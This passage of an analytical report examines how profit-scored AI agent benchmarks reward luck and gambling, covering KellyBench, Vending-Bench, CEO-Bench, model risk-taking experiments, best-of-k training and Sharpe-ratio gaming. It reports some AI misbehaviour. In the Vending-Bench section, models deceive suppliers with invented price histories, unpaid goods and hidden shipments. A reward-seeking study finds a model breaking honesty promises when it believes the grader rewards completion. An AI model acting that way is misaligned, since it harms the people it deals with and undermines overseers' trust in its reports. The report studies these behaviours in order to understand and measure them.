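Only three of the 25 runs made money, and six lost everything. Gemini's rank depends on how an evaluator summarises its five runs. It comes second by best run and fourth by mean. By median it comes last, because three of its runs ended with nothing, while Kimi's median run lost about 89%. If the evaluator left out bankrupt runs, Gemini's average would be −15% and it would come third, just behind Claude.

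The ranking of the top models is also uncertain. The first release of KellyBench tested eight models with three runs each, according to Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026). Webull's *AI Can Code, But It Can't Bet* reported that Claude did best, with a loss of 11%. After two more runs per model, GPT-5.4 was ahead. Grady and colleagues found no clear statistical difference between the two (p = 0.21), but they did find one between each of them and Kimi.

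### What was behind the best runs

In the best run of the whole test, GPT-5.4 staked 8% of its balance at a time. Its balance peaked at 2.3 times the starting £220, but it then lost ten bets in a row. It recovered with an £8.64 bet on Arsenal against Aston Villa, which had roughly a one-in-ten chance of winning and returned £86.40. The run ended with about £295. Without that payout, and with all its other bets unchanged, it would have finished about 5% down.

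Gemini's best run was one of its more careful ones. It updated its forecasting model every day and kept its stakes small. A programming error also made it calculate stakes from a fixed balance of £200, so they didn't grow as it won. Claude's best run used a quarter of the Kelly stake and never put more than 8% of its money on one bet. None of the three profitable runs made its profit by staking everything, so in this test a high best result is a sign of luck more than of reckless betting.

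A bettor who loses money on average can easily have a profitable season. Grady and colleagues created 50,000 artificial seasons for Claude by picking one of its runs and drawing daily returns from it at random. About a third of these seasons were profitable, even though Claude lost money on average.

The human results have the same problem, because each person played the season only once. A person with two years' experience of football modelling spent a week building a strategy, which then made 5.1% over the season from 39 bets. By the strategy's own probabilities, it had a 38% chance of losing money. An AI researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%. Both did better than any model's average.

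### Forecasts worse than the bookmakers'

Grady and colleagues conclude that poor forecasting was the main cause of the losses, and that poor stake sizing often made them worse. They measured forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, averaged over many forecasts. A lower log loss is better.

On the bets they placed, all five models had a higher log loss than the market. The gap was 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Claude, 0.054 for GLM-5, 0.068 for Gemini and 0.080 for Kimi. This ranking matches the order of their mean returns. A gap of 0.016 means a model typically gave the actual result a probability about 1.6% lower, in relative terms, than the market did. For Kimi, the figure is about 8%.

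These gaps probably overstate how bad the models were at forecasting matches in general, because a bettor bets when its estimate is more optimistic than the market's, and those are the matches where it is most likely to be wrong. The gaps still matter for profit, since a bettor can lose money only on the matches it bets on.

One of Claude's runs shows how a forecasting error becomes an oversized bet. On the first matchday, Burnley, newly promoted to the league, played the champions, Manchester City. The odds on a Burnley win were 8.0, which implies a probability of 12.5%, but Claude's forecasting model put it at 40.1%. With that estimate, the Kelly stake is

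(7 × 0.401 − 0.599)/7 = 31.5% of the balance.

Claude staked £17, about a quarter of that. If the odds were right, the bet had no edge and the correct Kelly stake was zero. Claude also bet on a draw and on a low score. It lost all three bets and 13% of its money on the first day.

Promoted teams caused trouble in 22 of the 25 runs, because agents had little recent data about them and no general method for dealing with this. Several agents noticed that a forecast was implausible and bet on it anyway. In the Claude run above, however, the agent rebuilt its forecasting model to rely more on the bookmakers' odds, recovered from £135 to £219 and finished almost level.

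Memory could have helped the agents, since the season had finished before their training data ended. One GPT-5.4 agent wrote that it remembered the score of the Burnley match, then decided it had to rely on its model. Grady and colleagues found no sign of agents using such knowledge, and the heavy losses make it unlikely that memory helped much.

### Six ways to go broke

Nearly every model discussed the Kelly stake in its reasoning, but many didn't use it. In seven runs, the agent wrote code to calculate the stake but never ran it when betting. In nine runs, the agent had no principled method of choosing stakes.

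Using the Kelly formula didn't guarantee a better result. GPT-5.4 wrote about the formula at length but staked simple percentages of its balance, and it had the best average result. The GLM-5 run that went bankrupt staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, but its forecasts were poor. It lasted until matchday 76.

The other five bankruptcies had different causes:

- A Gemini agent placed thirteen bets on the second matchday, worth 38% of its balance, and never recovered.
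- Another Gemini agent lowered its standards until it accepted bets on which it expected to lose up to 10% of the stake.
- A third Gemini agent staked £10 every time. That was under 5% of its starting money, but a fixed stake becomes a larger share of the balance after every loss. At £50, it is 20%.
- A Kimi agent sent a garbled command that placed £251, or 98% of its money, on Burnley against Luton. It had been about 16% ahead.
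- Another Kimi agent ignored its own Kelly calculation and staked everything on its final bet.

The agent that wrote the garbled command was ruined by it but had not intended to gamble. It had even written a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount. This is visible in the record of the run but not in the final balance.

The second Gemini case and the last Kimi case look most like deliberate gambling. But Grady and colleagues don't show that either agent was trying to exploit KellyBench's scoring, and an agent that misunderstood its task could have made the same choices.

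### The agent that bet pennies

One GPT-5.4 agent compared its forecasts with the market's and found its log loss slightly worse, at 0.974 against 0.971. It concluded that it had no edge and sensibly bet one penny on 60% of the matchdays. KellyBench requires at least one bet per matchday so that agents don't sit out the season, but it sets no minimum stake.

An agent that bet a penny on every matchday would risk only £1.20 of its £220 over the whole season. Even if it lost every bet, its return would be about −0.5%, and it would finish above all five models. This result is good by the first of the two tests for a remedy, because an agent with no edge does better by doing almost nothing. But the ranking doesn't show whether the agent investigated the market and found no edge or never looked for one.

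### What expert grading adds

To judge the strategies separately from the returns, Grady and colleagues asked people who had worked at betting funds to help write a scoring guide with 45 criteria, worth 52 points in all. For example, an agent gets two points for staking a fraction of the Kelly amount and one point for staking the full amount. It gets another point for treating promoted teams differently, and one for accounting for how testing many strategies makes some look good by chance.

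| Strategy | Share of rubric points | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% | −11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% | −7.9% |
| GLM-5 | 17.3% | −51.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.7% | −89.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | −66.0% |
| Human football modeller (one run) | 73.1% | +5.1% |

Gemini ranks second by best run but last by this score. Across individual runs, higher scores were only moderately correlated with higher returns. About 55% of runs that scored 0 to 5 points ended in ruin, compared with about 8% of those that scored 11 to 18.

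The rubric gives points for careful staking, so part of the link with ruin is built in. The correlation also mixes differences between models with differences between strategies. For instance, GPT-5.4 and Claude may have both written better plans and made fewer typing errors, in which case the correlation would partly reflect the lack of errors rather than the plans. Even the GPT-5.4 run that Grady and colleagues consider the model's most strategically sophisticated lost 32.9%, the worst result of the five.

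A stronger test changes the strategy and keeps the model the same. Grady and colleagues showed Claude the rubric in three extra runs. Claude's share of the rubric's points rose to 55%, and its average return was −0.7%. Giving Claude more than 30 research papers instead raised neither its rubric score nor its return. This suggests the rubric's criteria contain useful advice, but the evidence is only three runs of a single season, and an agent that barely bet would have done about as well.

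The rubric removes much of the reward for luck, since a winning long shot earns no points. But outsiders can't fully check it, because Grady and colleagues published only four of the criteria to keep developers from training models to satisfy them. The Claude experiment shows the need for this secrecy, since an agent that knows the criteria can roughly double its score without making a profit.

### Does a vending machine offer anything to gamble on?

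In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates prices by email and stocks a vending machine for a simulated year. Under its instructions, only the final bank balance counts. On Andon Labs' leaderboard in late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937.

The leaderboard also gives a spread for each model. Astra's is ±$1,074, and its lead over Opus 5 is about four times that. The $245 gap between the two Claude models means little, since their spreads are ±$2,094 and ±$1,181. The top ten models' spreads were between 5% and 19% of their averages. If these figures are standard deviations, the runs varied far less than the lottery agent's, which have a standard deviation more than twice their mean. If they are standard errors, the standard deviations are about 2.2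 times as large, which is still far less variation than the lottery agent's.

Earlier models were less consistent. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between breakdowns in the original Vending-Bench and when the model's working memory filled up. Such breakdowns can cause less variation between runs as models become more reliable.

In Vending-Bench 2, suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and deliveries may arrive late. An agent that pays one cheap supplier for a very large order is taking a bet like the insurer's, which usually saves some money but occasionally loses the whole payment. But because demand is limited, the simulation offers no bets with a small chance of a very large gain.

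An agent can lose more profit through too much caution than through too much risk. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th, according to 新智元's Chinese-language article *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It ordered too little at a time to get wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. It had recognised that it was being tested and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. Larger orders would probably have raised its expected profit, so placing them would not have been a gamble in this report's sense.

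Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, Grok $10,537 and Opus $9,235. A money score can reward dishonesty as well as gambling, but dishonesty can also raise the average profit, whereas a fair gamble only spreads out the results. No published account of Vending-Bench 2 documents an agent gambling to improve its score.

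Andon Labs' 77-hour test with real businesses had more ways to lose money than to make it. GPT-6.2 Astra's five businesses lost between $18 and $254 each. Faisal reports that Astra spent just $65 per business on advertising, out of a starting balance of $1,000. Claude Fable 5.2 lost $503 on a single business that printed funeral programmes, about half of what its five businesses lost together. On Andon Labs' figures, Astra ranks first by mean, median, best business and worst business. Claude ranks second by mean, median and best business, but last by worst business, behind Gemini 4 Neon.

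### A software company that can grow or collapse

CEO-Bench allows much larger gains. Its simulated software company can win customers from 26 groups, and a good reputation attracts more customers. The designers estimate very roughly that a perfect strategy could turn the starting $1 million into $2.2 billion. An agent that goes bankrupt loses only the $1 million.

Some of the agent's choices are bets. A research project takes an uncertain length of time and improves the product by a random amount. Advertising costs money immediately, but the revenue it brings in arrives later and depends on rivals and the economy. An agent that spends heavily on early growth may therefore become rich or run out of cash before customers pay.

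*CEO-Bench* ran each of 16 models three times and listed them by their best run. Its results table shows each model's number of bankruptcies next to its best balance. If a bankrupt run counts as zero, these figures put bounds on each model's mean balance.

| Model | Bankrupt runs | Best final balance | Mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million | $4.2–8.4 million |
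| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million | $3.8 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million | $0.8–1.6 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37 million | $0.12–0.37 million |

Unlike in KellyBench, ranking by the mean instead of the best run doesn't change the order of the top models. GPT-5.6 Sol stays second because its one success was large enough to offset two failures. Sol's median is zero, below that of Qwen, which lost most of its starting money but never went bankrupt. An owner of many such companies might reasonably prefer Sol, but an owner of only one might not.

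Three runs are too few to tell how often Sol succeeds. If its true chance of surviving is one in three, there is a 30% chance that all three runs go bankrupt, which would have put it near the bottom of the list instead of second. Opus 4.8 was just as erratic, finishing one run with $2.4 million and going bankrupt on about day 134 of another.

It isn't clear that Sol was gambling. In its best run, it won customers very quickly, then wound the business down until it had no customers left by day 420. Its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. A bold growth plan could produce this pattern, but so could a good plan carried out badly. The published analysis describes the models' strategies but doesn't document a case of an agent choosing a risky plan to improve its score. To find one, an evaluator could check whether an agent forecast a high chance of bankruptcy and went ahead even though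 a safer plan had the same expected profit.

All three runs of each model used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulation's random events. Chance events in one part of the business also don't depend on what the agent does in other parts. For example, an agent that keeps paying for market research discovers new customer groups in the same order in every run. The three runs therefore share some of their luck, just as KellyBench's runs share one football season.

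The comparison with a simple program has a similar weakness. The program, which followed fixed rules and used no AI, finished with $15.8 million, more than any model. But the designers tried many versions of the rules and reported the best, so some of its lead may come from picking rules that happened to suit the simulation. It would be fairer to choose the rules using one set of random events and test them on another.

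The software around a model also affects its result. When the researchers ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in programming tools (Claude Code and Codex, respectively), both took far fewer actions per simulated day and earned less. A low balance can therefore reflect a poor setup as well as bad luck, a bad bet or a lack of skill.

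## Do AI agents take more risk because of how they are scored?

A gambling agent can finish first even if the score has changed nobody's behaviour. It can also finish first because the score influenced its developer, its training or the agent itself. An evaluator would need different evidence for each explanation.

| Route | How a gambling agent reaches the top | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
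| Luck | Some agents gamble anyway, and one of them has a lucky run | The winner falls back when the evaluator reruns it |
| Configuration | A developer enters a riskier version to improve its chance of first place | The developer had a version with the same or a better average and less spread, but didn't enter it |
| Reading the goal | The agent learns what counts, or where it ranks, and raises its stakes | The same model stakes more on the same bets when only the scoring rule or the displayed rank changes |
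| Training | Training on the score makes risky habits more common | Copies of one model, trained on different scores, stake different amounts on new bets |

### Luck and configuration

If ten agents play like the steady agent and ten like the lottery agent, and none of them knows about the ranking, the chance that a lottery agent is first after one run each is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or 84%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's best KellyBench run was also far above its average. The luck route is well established, and anyone who wants to demonstrate one of the other routes has to rule out luck first.

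The best evidence for the configuration route comes from the M6 contest, where at least one human entrant adjusted risk to improve the chance of winning a prize. A developer of AI agents could do the same with a sentence or two of instructions. In an auction experiment in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), language models set a reserve price, the lowest bid a seller will accept. A high reserve can bring in more money but makes a sale less likely. Models instructed to be risk-seeking set higher reserves, while models instructed to be risk-averse set about the same reserves as models given neither instruction. The models were cautious by default, so a developer who wanted an agent to gamble would probably have to instruct it to.

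This shows that developers can do it, but not that any of them has done it to win an AI contest. It can't explain Qwen's win in Alpha Arena's first season, because Nof1 wrote one set of instructions for all six models.

### A slot machine that loses money

Alpha Arena's rank-aware mode could have shown whether agents themselves respond to a ranking, but each model had only one run. The oversized bets in KellyBench are also inconclusive, since many came from bad forecasts or plain errors. Experiments with simple bets provide clearer evidence because researchers can repeat them thousands of times.

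In the largest of these, a team led from the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea gave six language models $100 a game to play a slot machine (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025, *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*). Each bet had a 30% chance of paying back three times the stake. Bets therefore lost 10% of the stake on average, and the most profitable choice was to stop at once. Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it chose its own stakes, from $5 to $100. Both sets of games used 32 versions of the instructions.

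| Model | Bankrupt with $10 stakes | Bankrupt with its own stakes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

The table makes letting models choose their stakes look riskier than it is. A model with fixed $10 stakes has to lose at least ten bets to go broke, and the average game with fixed stakes lasted only about two to nine rounds, depending on the model, which is too few to go broke. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison with three of the models. One group always staked the maximum, and the other could stake any amount up to it. The group that could choose still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average, depending on the maximum.

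A further test with LLaMA shows why. LLaMA went bankrupt in 2% of games when every stake was $70, and in 5% when it could choose a stake of up to $70 but had to keep it for the whole game. When it could choose again each round, it went bankrupt in 85% of games, even though its average stake was under $35. The main difference was how long it kept betting. With the fixed $70 stake, it bet again after a first loss only 18% of the time and played one round on average. When it could choose a new stake each round, it always bet again after a first loss and played about 16 rounds. Each bet lost 10% of the stake on average, so a player who keeps betting will almost always go bankrupt.

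### Targets and instructions to maximise

In a second task, the same six models could stop or choose among three gambles that lost money on average. In the version for LLaMA and Gemma, the riskiest gamble had a 10% chance of paying nine times the stake, and the safest had a 50% chance of paying 1.8 times the stake. Both lost 10% of the stake on average. Telling the models to set their own target balance raised the bankruptcy rate across all six from about 19% to 36%. It also raised the share of choices for the riskiest gamble from 26–32% to 38–42%.

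A target can give an agent the same reason to gamble as a rival's balance does. Suppose a model has $70 and a target of $100, and can stake $10 at a time. One win on the riskiest gamble gains $80, enough to reach the target. The safest gamble gains only $8 per win, so the model would need at least four wins. But reaching a target can't be the whole explanation, because by a strict count the models raised their targets during play in 25% to 37% of the games where they set their own.

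An instruction to maximise reward is closer to the goal in a profit benchmark. It made no difference to bankruptcies in this second task, but it led to more in the slot-machine games where models chose their stakes.

Every bet lowered these models' expected profit, so a mean-profit score would have ranked them below an agent that never played. They weren't exploiting a score. Some of the gambling happened because the models hadn't worked out the odds. In a test with five of them, letting the models choose their own stakes raised the bankruptcy rate by an average of 22 percentage points. When the instructions explained that stopping at once had the highest expected value, the increase was only 8 points. LLaMA still went bankrupt in 47% of games after reading this. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may not need the explanation.

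### Do models gamble to beat rivals?

Rong, Huang and colleagues (*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, 2026) had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em in 30 sessions of 100 hands. Against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 was the boldest, voluntarily betting in about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most cautious. When six different models shared a table, GPT-5.4 became bolder and won 30.8% of all hands, and Gemini became more cautious and won 8.1%.

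A player can win more hands without winning more chips, because it loses chips on the hands it enters and doesn't win. The published win rates imply that GPT-5.4 entered and lost about 23% of all hands, compared with about 8% for Gemini. Bold play in poker can also raise a player's expected profit by making opponents fold, so it isn't a gamble that only widens the spread of results.

Rong and colleagues also gave one player fewer chips than the others. Most models then played more cautiously, although a player who is behind and cares only about first place should take more risk. The researchers never changed how they scored or ranked the players, so the experiment shows differences in how readily the models take risks more than an effect of scoring.

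A simulated race to develop AI comes closer to a winner-take-all contest. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models run rival companies that choose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company in front at the end wins 100 points. The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings, including the prize. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the experiment.

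These rules strongly reward a small gamble. If two companies choose safe development for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 points each, including half the prize. If one makes a single unsafe choice, it wins outright. With a maximum risk of 60%, its chance of a setback is only 6.7%, and its expected score is about 103. But if both choose unsafe development every time, each has an expected score of about 27.

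The seven models that Pham and colleagues tested had no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices responded differently to a rival's moves and to being ahead or behind. The models didn't take steadily more risk as companies were added to the race. They could often recall the rules but made mistakes tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Presenting the same game differently could also change their choices. The paper's title calls the models' policies extreme, but every race had a prize for the leader, so it isn't clear how much the prize contributed to those policies.

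### When the volatile agents finish last

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), models post memes on a simulated social network to earn karma, which are points from other users' votes. The simulation removes 30% of harmful memes and deducts karma. In a tournament between ten models that could see one another's totals, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B chose harmful memes most often. They had the most volatile earnings relative to their average gain, and finished ninth and tenth. The winner, Qwen3-235B, ended with more than twice as much karma as the last-placed model.

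This doesn't contradict contest theory. An agent trying to overtake a rival needs a small chance of a large gain, but the risky memes offered a small gain and risked a large loss. In an average event, the best harmless meme earned 5,425 karma if the model posted it to the right community. The best harmful one earned about 5,700 if it stayed up but lost about 3,800 if the simulation removed it, for an average of 2,854. Compared with the harmless meme, the harmful one could leave the model about 300 karma better off or about 9,200 worse off.

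The models' rank made little difference to this choice. Models ranked above the median picked harmful memes 37.2% of the time, and those ranked below it did so 37.8% of the time. This comparison is weak because different models held different positions.

In a separate experiment, Sakib and colleagues tested the effect of the rules more directly by giving three models the same 33 events and changing one part of the instructions at a time. Telling the models to maximise karma aggressively, as the only measure of success, lowered the share of harmful picks by 2 percentage points (95% interval: −12 to +8). Adding a rule that eliminated any agent with less than 50,000 karma raised the share from 29.6% to 38.8% (interval for the increase: 1 to 17 points).

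Elimination resembles a winner-take-all ranking because an agent that falls far short of the cutoff loses no more than one that just misses it. But the harmful memes made it harder to reach 50,000 on average, and the models didn't know the exact payoffs. They may have believed that provocative posts earn more, or the threat of elimination may have made them more willing to break rules. This result and the one on self-set targets in the Gwangju study show that what a model reads about its goal can change the risks it takes. It is plausible but not yet shown that seeing a ranking will make a model gamble for first place.

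### What training rewards

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning. If the reward is profit, a fair bet of 10 and a fair bet of 100 both have an expected profit of zero, so training favors neither. A short training run may still reinforce a large bet that happened to win.

Training an agent on expected profit favours overbetting when a bet has a positive edge. Baumann and colleagues found this effect in an experiment, but their agent was much simpler than a language model.

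Some newer methods instead reward the best of several attempts. The best-of-k score is the expected highest reward among k independent attempts. With one attempt, it is the mean, as Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) note in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. With more attempts, two strategies with the same mean can have very different scores. The table shows best-of-k scores for five of the agents from the start of this report.

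| Agent | 1 attempt | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steady | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Insurer | 100 | 117 | 120 | 120 |
| Bold | 140 | 157 | 160 | 160 |
| Lottery | 100 | 183 | 311 | 460 |

With only two attempts, the lottery agent beats the bold agent and the insurer beats the steady one, though neither winner has any edge.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, derive how strongly such training should reinforce each attempt. When only the best of N attempts counts, they multiply the usual weight by N × q^(N−1), where q is the chance that another attempt does worse. With N = 8, an attempt better than 95% of the others gets about 90 times the multiplier of a median attempt. They describe the result as "winner-take-all dynamics". The full title of an earlier method, *RSPO* (2025), includes the term "risk-seeking".

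This is a sensible way to train for many tasks. For example, a programmer can generate 1,024 versions of a program, time them all and keep the fastest. On such a task, the method of Ramasubramanian and colleagues produced programs up to 7.7 times as fast as the originals, while models trained in two standard ways mostly copied the program they were given. But a shop owner can't run the same year many times and keep only the best result.

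Training a model to succeed at least once in many attempts may also make it worse on a single attempt. Ousherovitch and Tewari trained some copies of a small model on mathematics problems in the ordinary way and others to succeed at least once in 64 attempts. The copies trained for 64 attempts solved 67.6% of problems within 64 attempts, against 59.8% for ordinary training, but only 13.5% on a single attempt, against 15.8%. The single-attempt difference is only about as large as its standard error, so it could be due to chance, though copies trained for 4 and 16 attempts fell in between, as expected if the effect is real. These experiments didn't involve money, so it is unknown whether a model trained this way would also place larger bets.

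Training might also teach a model to look for whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training, all before any safety training. The researchers taught copies of each version opposite beliefs about what the grader wanted. When a late version believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, it broke an explicit promise to be honest in 87% of cases, compared with 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

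The study did not involve gambling, but a model this sensitive to its grader might well gamble if it had learned that only first place counted. Researchers could test this with the same method. They would teach one copy of the model that the grader rewards average profit and another that the grader rewards finishing first, then offer both copies the same fair bets.

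## Can dividing profit by risk fix the score?

Many trading tests divide an agent's return by a measure of its risk, so that an agent can't raise its score just by betting more. The best-known ratio of this kind is the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe developed in 1966 to evaluate mutual fund managers. It removes the reward for leverage, but an agent can still raise it without skill, and over a few weeks of trading it is mostly noise.

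### Four ratios for one year of returns

Suppose an agent trades for a year, while a share index serves as the benchmark and cash earns 1% a quarter.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | +10% | −2% | −2% | +6% |
| Share index | +8% | −4% | 0% | +4% |

The agent's returns above cash are +9, −3, −3 and +5 points, which average 2 and have a standard deviation of 6.

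| Ratio | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe | Average return above cash ÷ standard deviation of that return | 2/6 | 0.33 |
| Sortino | Average return above a target ÷ downside deviation | 2/2.12 | 0.94 |
| Calmar | Annual return ÷ largest drawdown | 12.0/3.96 | 3.0 |
| Information | Average return above a benchmark ÷ standard deviation of the difference | 1/2 | 0.50 |

The Sortino ratio measures risk using only results below a target, here the cash rate. The agent missed the target by 3 points in two of the four quarters, so its downside deviation is √((3² + 3²)/4) = 2.12. The largest drawdown comes from the two losses in a row, which leave 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of the earlier peak. The information ratio uses returns relative to the index, which the agent beat by 2 points in three quarters and trailed by 2 in the other.

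### Leverage cancels out

Now suppose the agent borrows as much money as it owns, at the cash rate, and doubles every position. Its returns above cash become +18, −6, −6 and +10. The average becomes 4 and the standard deviation 12, so the Sharpe ratio is still 0.33. Like the M6 investment score, it stays the same at any level of leverage. The Sortino ratio doesn't change either. The Calmar ratio falls to about 2.0, because interest on the loan lowers the return and deepens the drawdown.

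If the loan costs 2% a quarter instead of 1%, the average return above cash falls to 3 and the Sharpe ratio to 0.25. Leverage therefore lowers the score slightly with real borrowing costs.

The Sharpe ratio doesn't show whether an agent sizes its bets well, which is half of skill as this report defines it. On the even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, a bettor who stakes a share f of the balance has an average return of 0.2f and a standard deviation of 0.98f, so the ratio is 0.20 whether the bettor stakes the Kelly amount or nearly everything.

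### A steady 1% a month

Suppose a strategy gains 1% a month with probability 99% and loses 99% with probability 1%. Its expected profit is 0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 99% = 0. The chance that a year passes without the loss is 0.99¹², or 89%. In such a year, the strategy makes twelve equal gains totalling 12.7% after compounding, with no volatility and no drawdown. If cash earns nothing, the Sharpe, Sortino and Calmar ratios all divide a profit by zero, so all three are infinite.

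With unlimited data, the strategy's Sharpe ratio would be zero, as it should be. But as with the doubling strategy, most short records contain no disaster, and an evaluator would need about 25 years of monthly returns for a 95% chance of seeing one.

By contrast, a strategy that can't lose may get only a moderate score. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, imagined analysts who know which companies in each industry will do best over the coming year. They buy the better half and bet against the worse half. On American share prices from 1981 to 1999, this strategy would have gained between 46% and 101% every year, with a Sharpe ratio of 4.26.

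The standard deviation holds the score down because it treats an unusually large gain as risk. If the analysts had given away the part of each year's gain above 60%, their average return would have fallen from 64% to 57%, but their Sharpe ratio would have risen to about 11.7, based on the yearly figures that Goetzmann and colleagues published.

Traders can earn a fee for giving up large gains by selling call options. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, so the seller gives up any gain above that price. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. Its seller also collects a fee and usually pays nothing, but owes a lot if the market crashes, like the insurer from the start of this report.

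Goetzmann and colleagues calculated how much selling options can raise a Sharpe ratio. In their example, an index alone has a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. Selling the right number of calls raises it to 0.731, and selling puts as well raises it to 0.743. The options trade at standard model prices, and the trader makes no forecasts. The true ratio also rises, so more data wouldn't remove the improvement. The portfolio that scores 0.743 sells 2.58 puts for each unit of the index, with a strike price 12% below the index's current level. If the index fell by 30%, the portfolio would lose about three quarters of its value.

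The hedge fund Integral Investment Management seems to have used a similar strategy. Its manager boasted in 1998 of "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry". According to press reports that Goetzmann and colleagues cite, he promised gains of 1% to 2% a month unless the relevant shares fell by more than 30%, and had sold puts on American share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

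Trading costs don't solve the problem. Ingersoll and Welch found that gaming can substantially change the popular performance measures even when transactions are expensive.

### Changing the stakes midway

An agent can also manipulate its Sharpe ratio by changing its stakes after seeing its early results. Suppose its strategy earns 1% a month above cash on average, with a standard deviation of 4%, but it averages −1% a month over the first six months. If it keeps its stakes the same, its expected average for the year is about zero, and so is its ratio. If it multiplies its stakes by five, the second half of the year counts for much more than the first. The expected average for the year is then 2% a month, the standard deviation is about 15%, and the monthly ratio is about 0.14.

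Raising the stakes can improve the ratio even when the agent has no edge. If the expected return in the second half is zero, keeping the stakes the same gives a monthly ratio of about −0.12, while multiplying them by five gives about −0.03. When the average return is negative, more volatility brings the ratio closer to zero.

After a lucky start, the agent should do the opposite. Goetzmann and colleagues show that it should then aim for an average return of

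past average × (1 + 1/S²)/(1 + 1/T²),

where S is its Sharpe ratio so far and T is the ratio it can expect from now on. If the agent averaged 2% a month with a ratio of 0.5, and its strategy's true ratio is 0.25, the target is 0.59% a month. It should therefore cut its usual stakes by about 40%.

This could also explain the mid-year pattern that Brown and colleagues found in mutual funds. Managers who wanted a high Sharpe ratio would take more risk after a bad start even if they didn't care about their rank. In Alpha Arena, Nof1 showed each model its Sharpe ratio, which is the information an agent would need to adjust its stakes this way.

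### Why unskilled managers can copy a good record

Although a more complicated formula might catch some of these tricks, Foster and Young (2010) proved in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that no payment rule based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones.

Suppose a skilled manager can earn 1% every month without risk, turning 100 into 112.7 in a year. An unskilled manager can imitate this record with fair bets that turn 100 into 112.7 with a probability of 100/112.7, or 89%. Until one of those bets loses, the two records are identical, so any formula that uses only returns must give both managers the same score.

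The unskilled manager earns almost as much by imitating the skilled one. If each runs a $100 million fund and keeps 20% of the profit, the skilled manager earns about $2.5 million a year and the unskilled one about $2.25 million on average. The unskilled manager's clients make no profit on average before the fee, so the fee comes out of their savings.

Paying the bonus only after five years would reduce the imitator's chance of collecting it to about 55%, which is still a good bet for someone with no skill. Foster and Young found that unskilled managers can capture a large share of the fees even if the fund postpones bonuses, takes them back after losses or imposes penalties. Imitating a better record is harder. An imitator making fair bets has only a 10% chance of matching a manager who multiplies the clients' money by ten, but if 1,000 managers try, about 100 will succeed.

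Foster and Young note that some performance measures, unlike payment rules, can't be manipulated. One likely reason is that a score can fall without limit after a disaster, but an employer can't take unlimited money back from a manager.

They also found that postponed bonuses and similar reforms won't stop the gaming unless managers reveal their positions and strategies. Fund investors often can't see these, but an evaluator with an AI agent's list of trades can calculate what the agent would owe after a crash.

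### How uncertain is a Sharpe ratio?

Many tests of AI agents are so short that the Sharpe ratio would say little even if no agent tried to manipulate it. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out its sampling error. If returns are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard error of a ratio S measured over n periods is about

√((1 + S²/2)/n).

For daily returns, S is small and the error is close to 1/√n. Analysts usually convert a daily ratio to an annual one by multiplying it by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, which multiplies the error by the same factor. Cryptocurrencies trade every day, so over the 17 days of Alpha Arena's first season, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio was about √(365/17) = 4.6, and a model with no skill could easily have scored +5 or −5.

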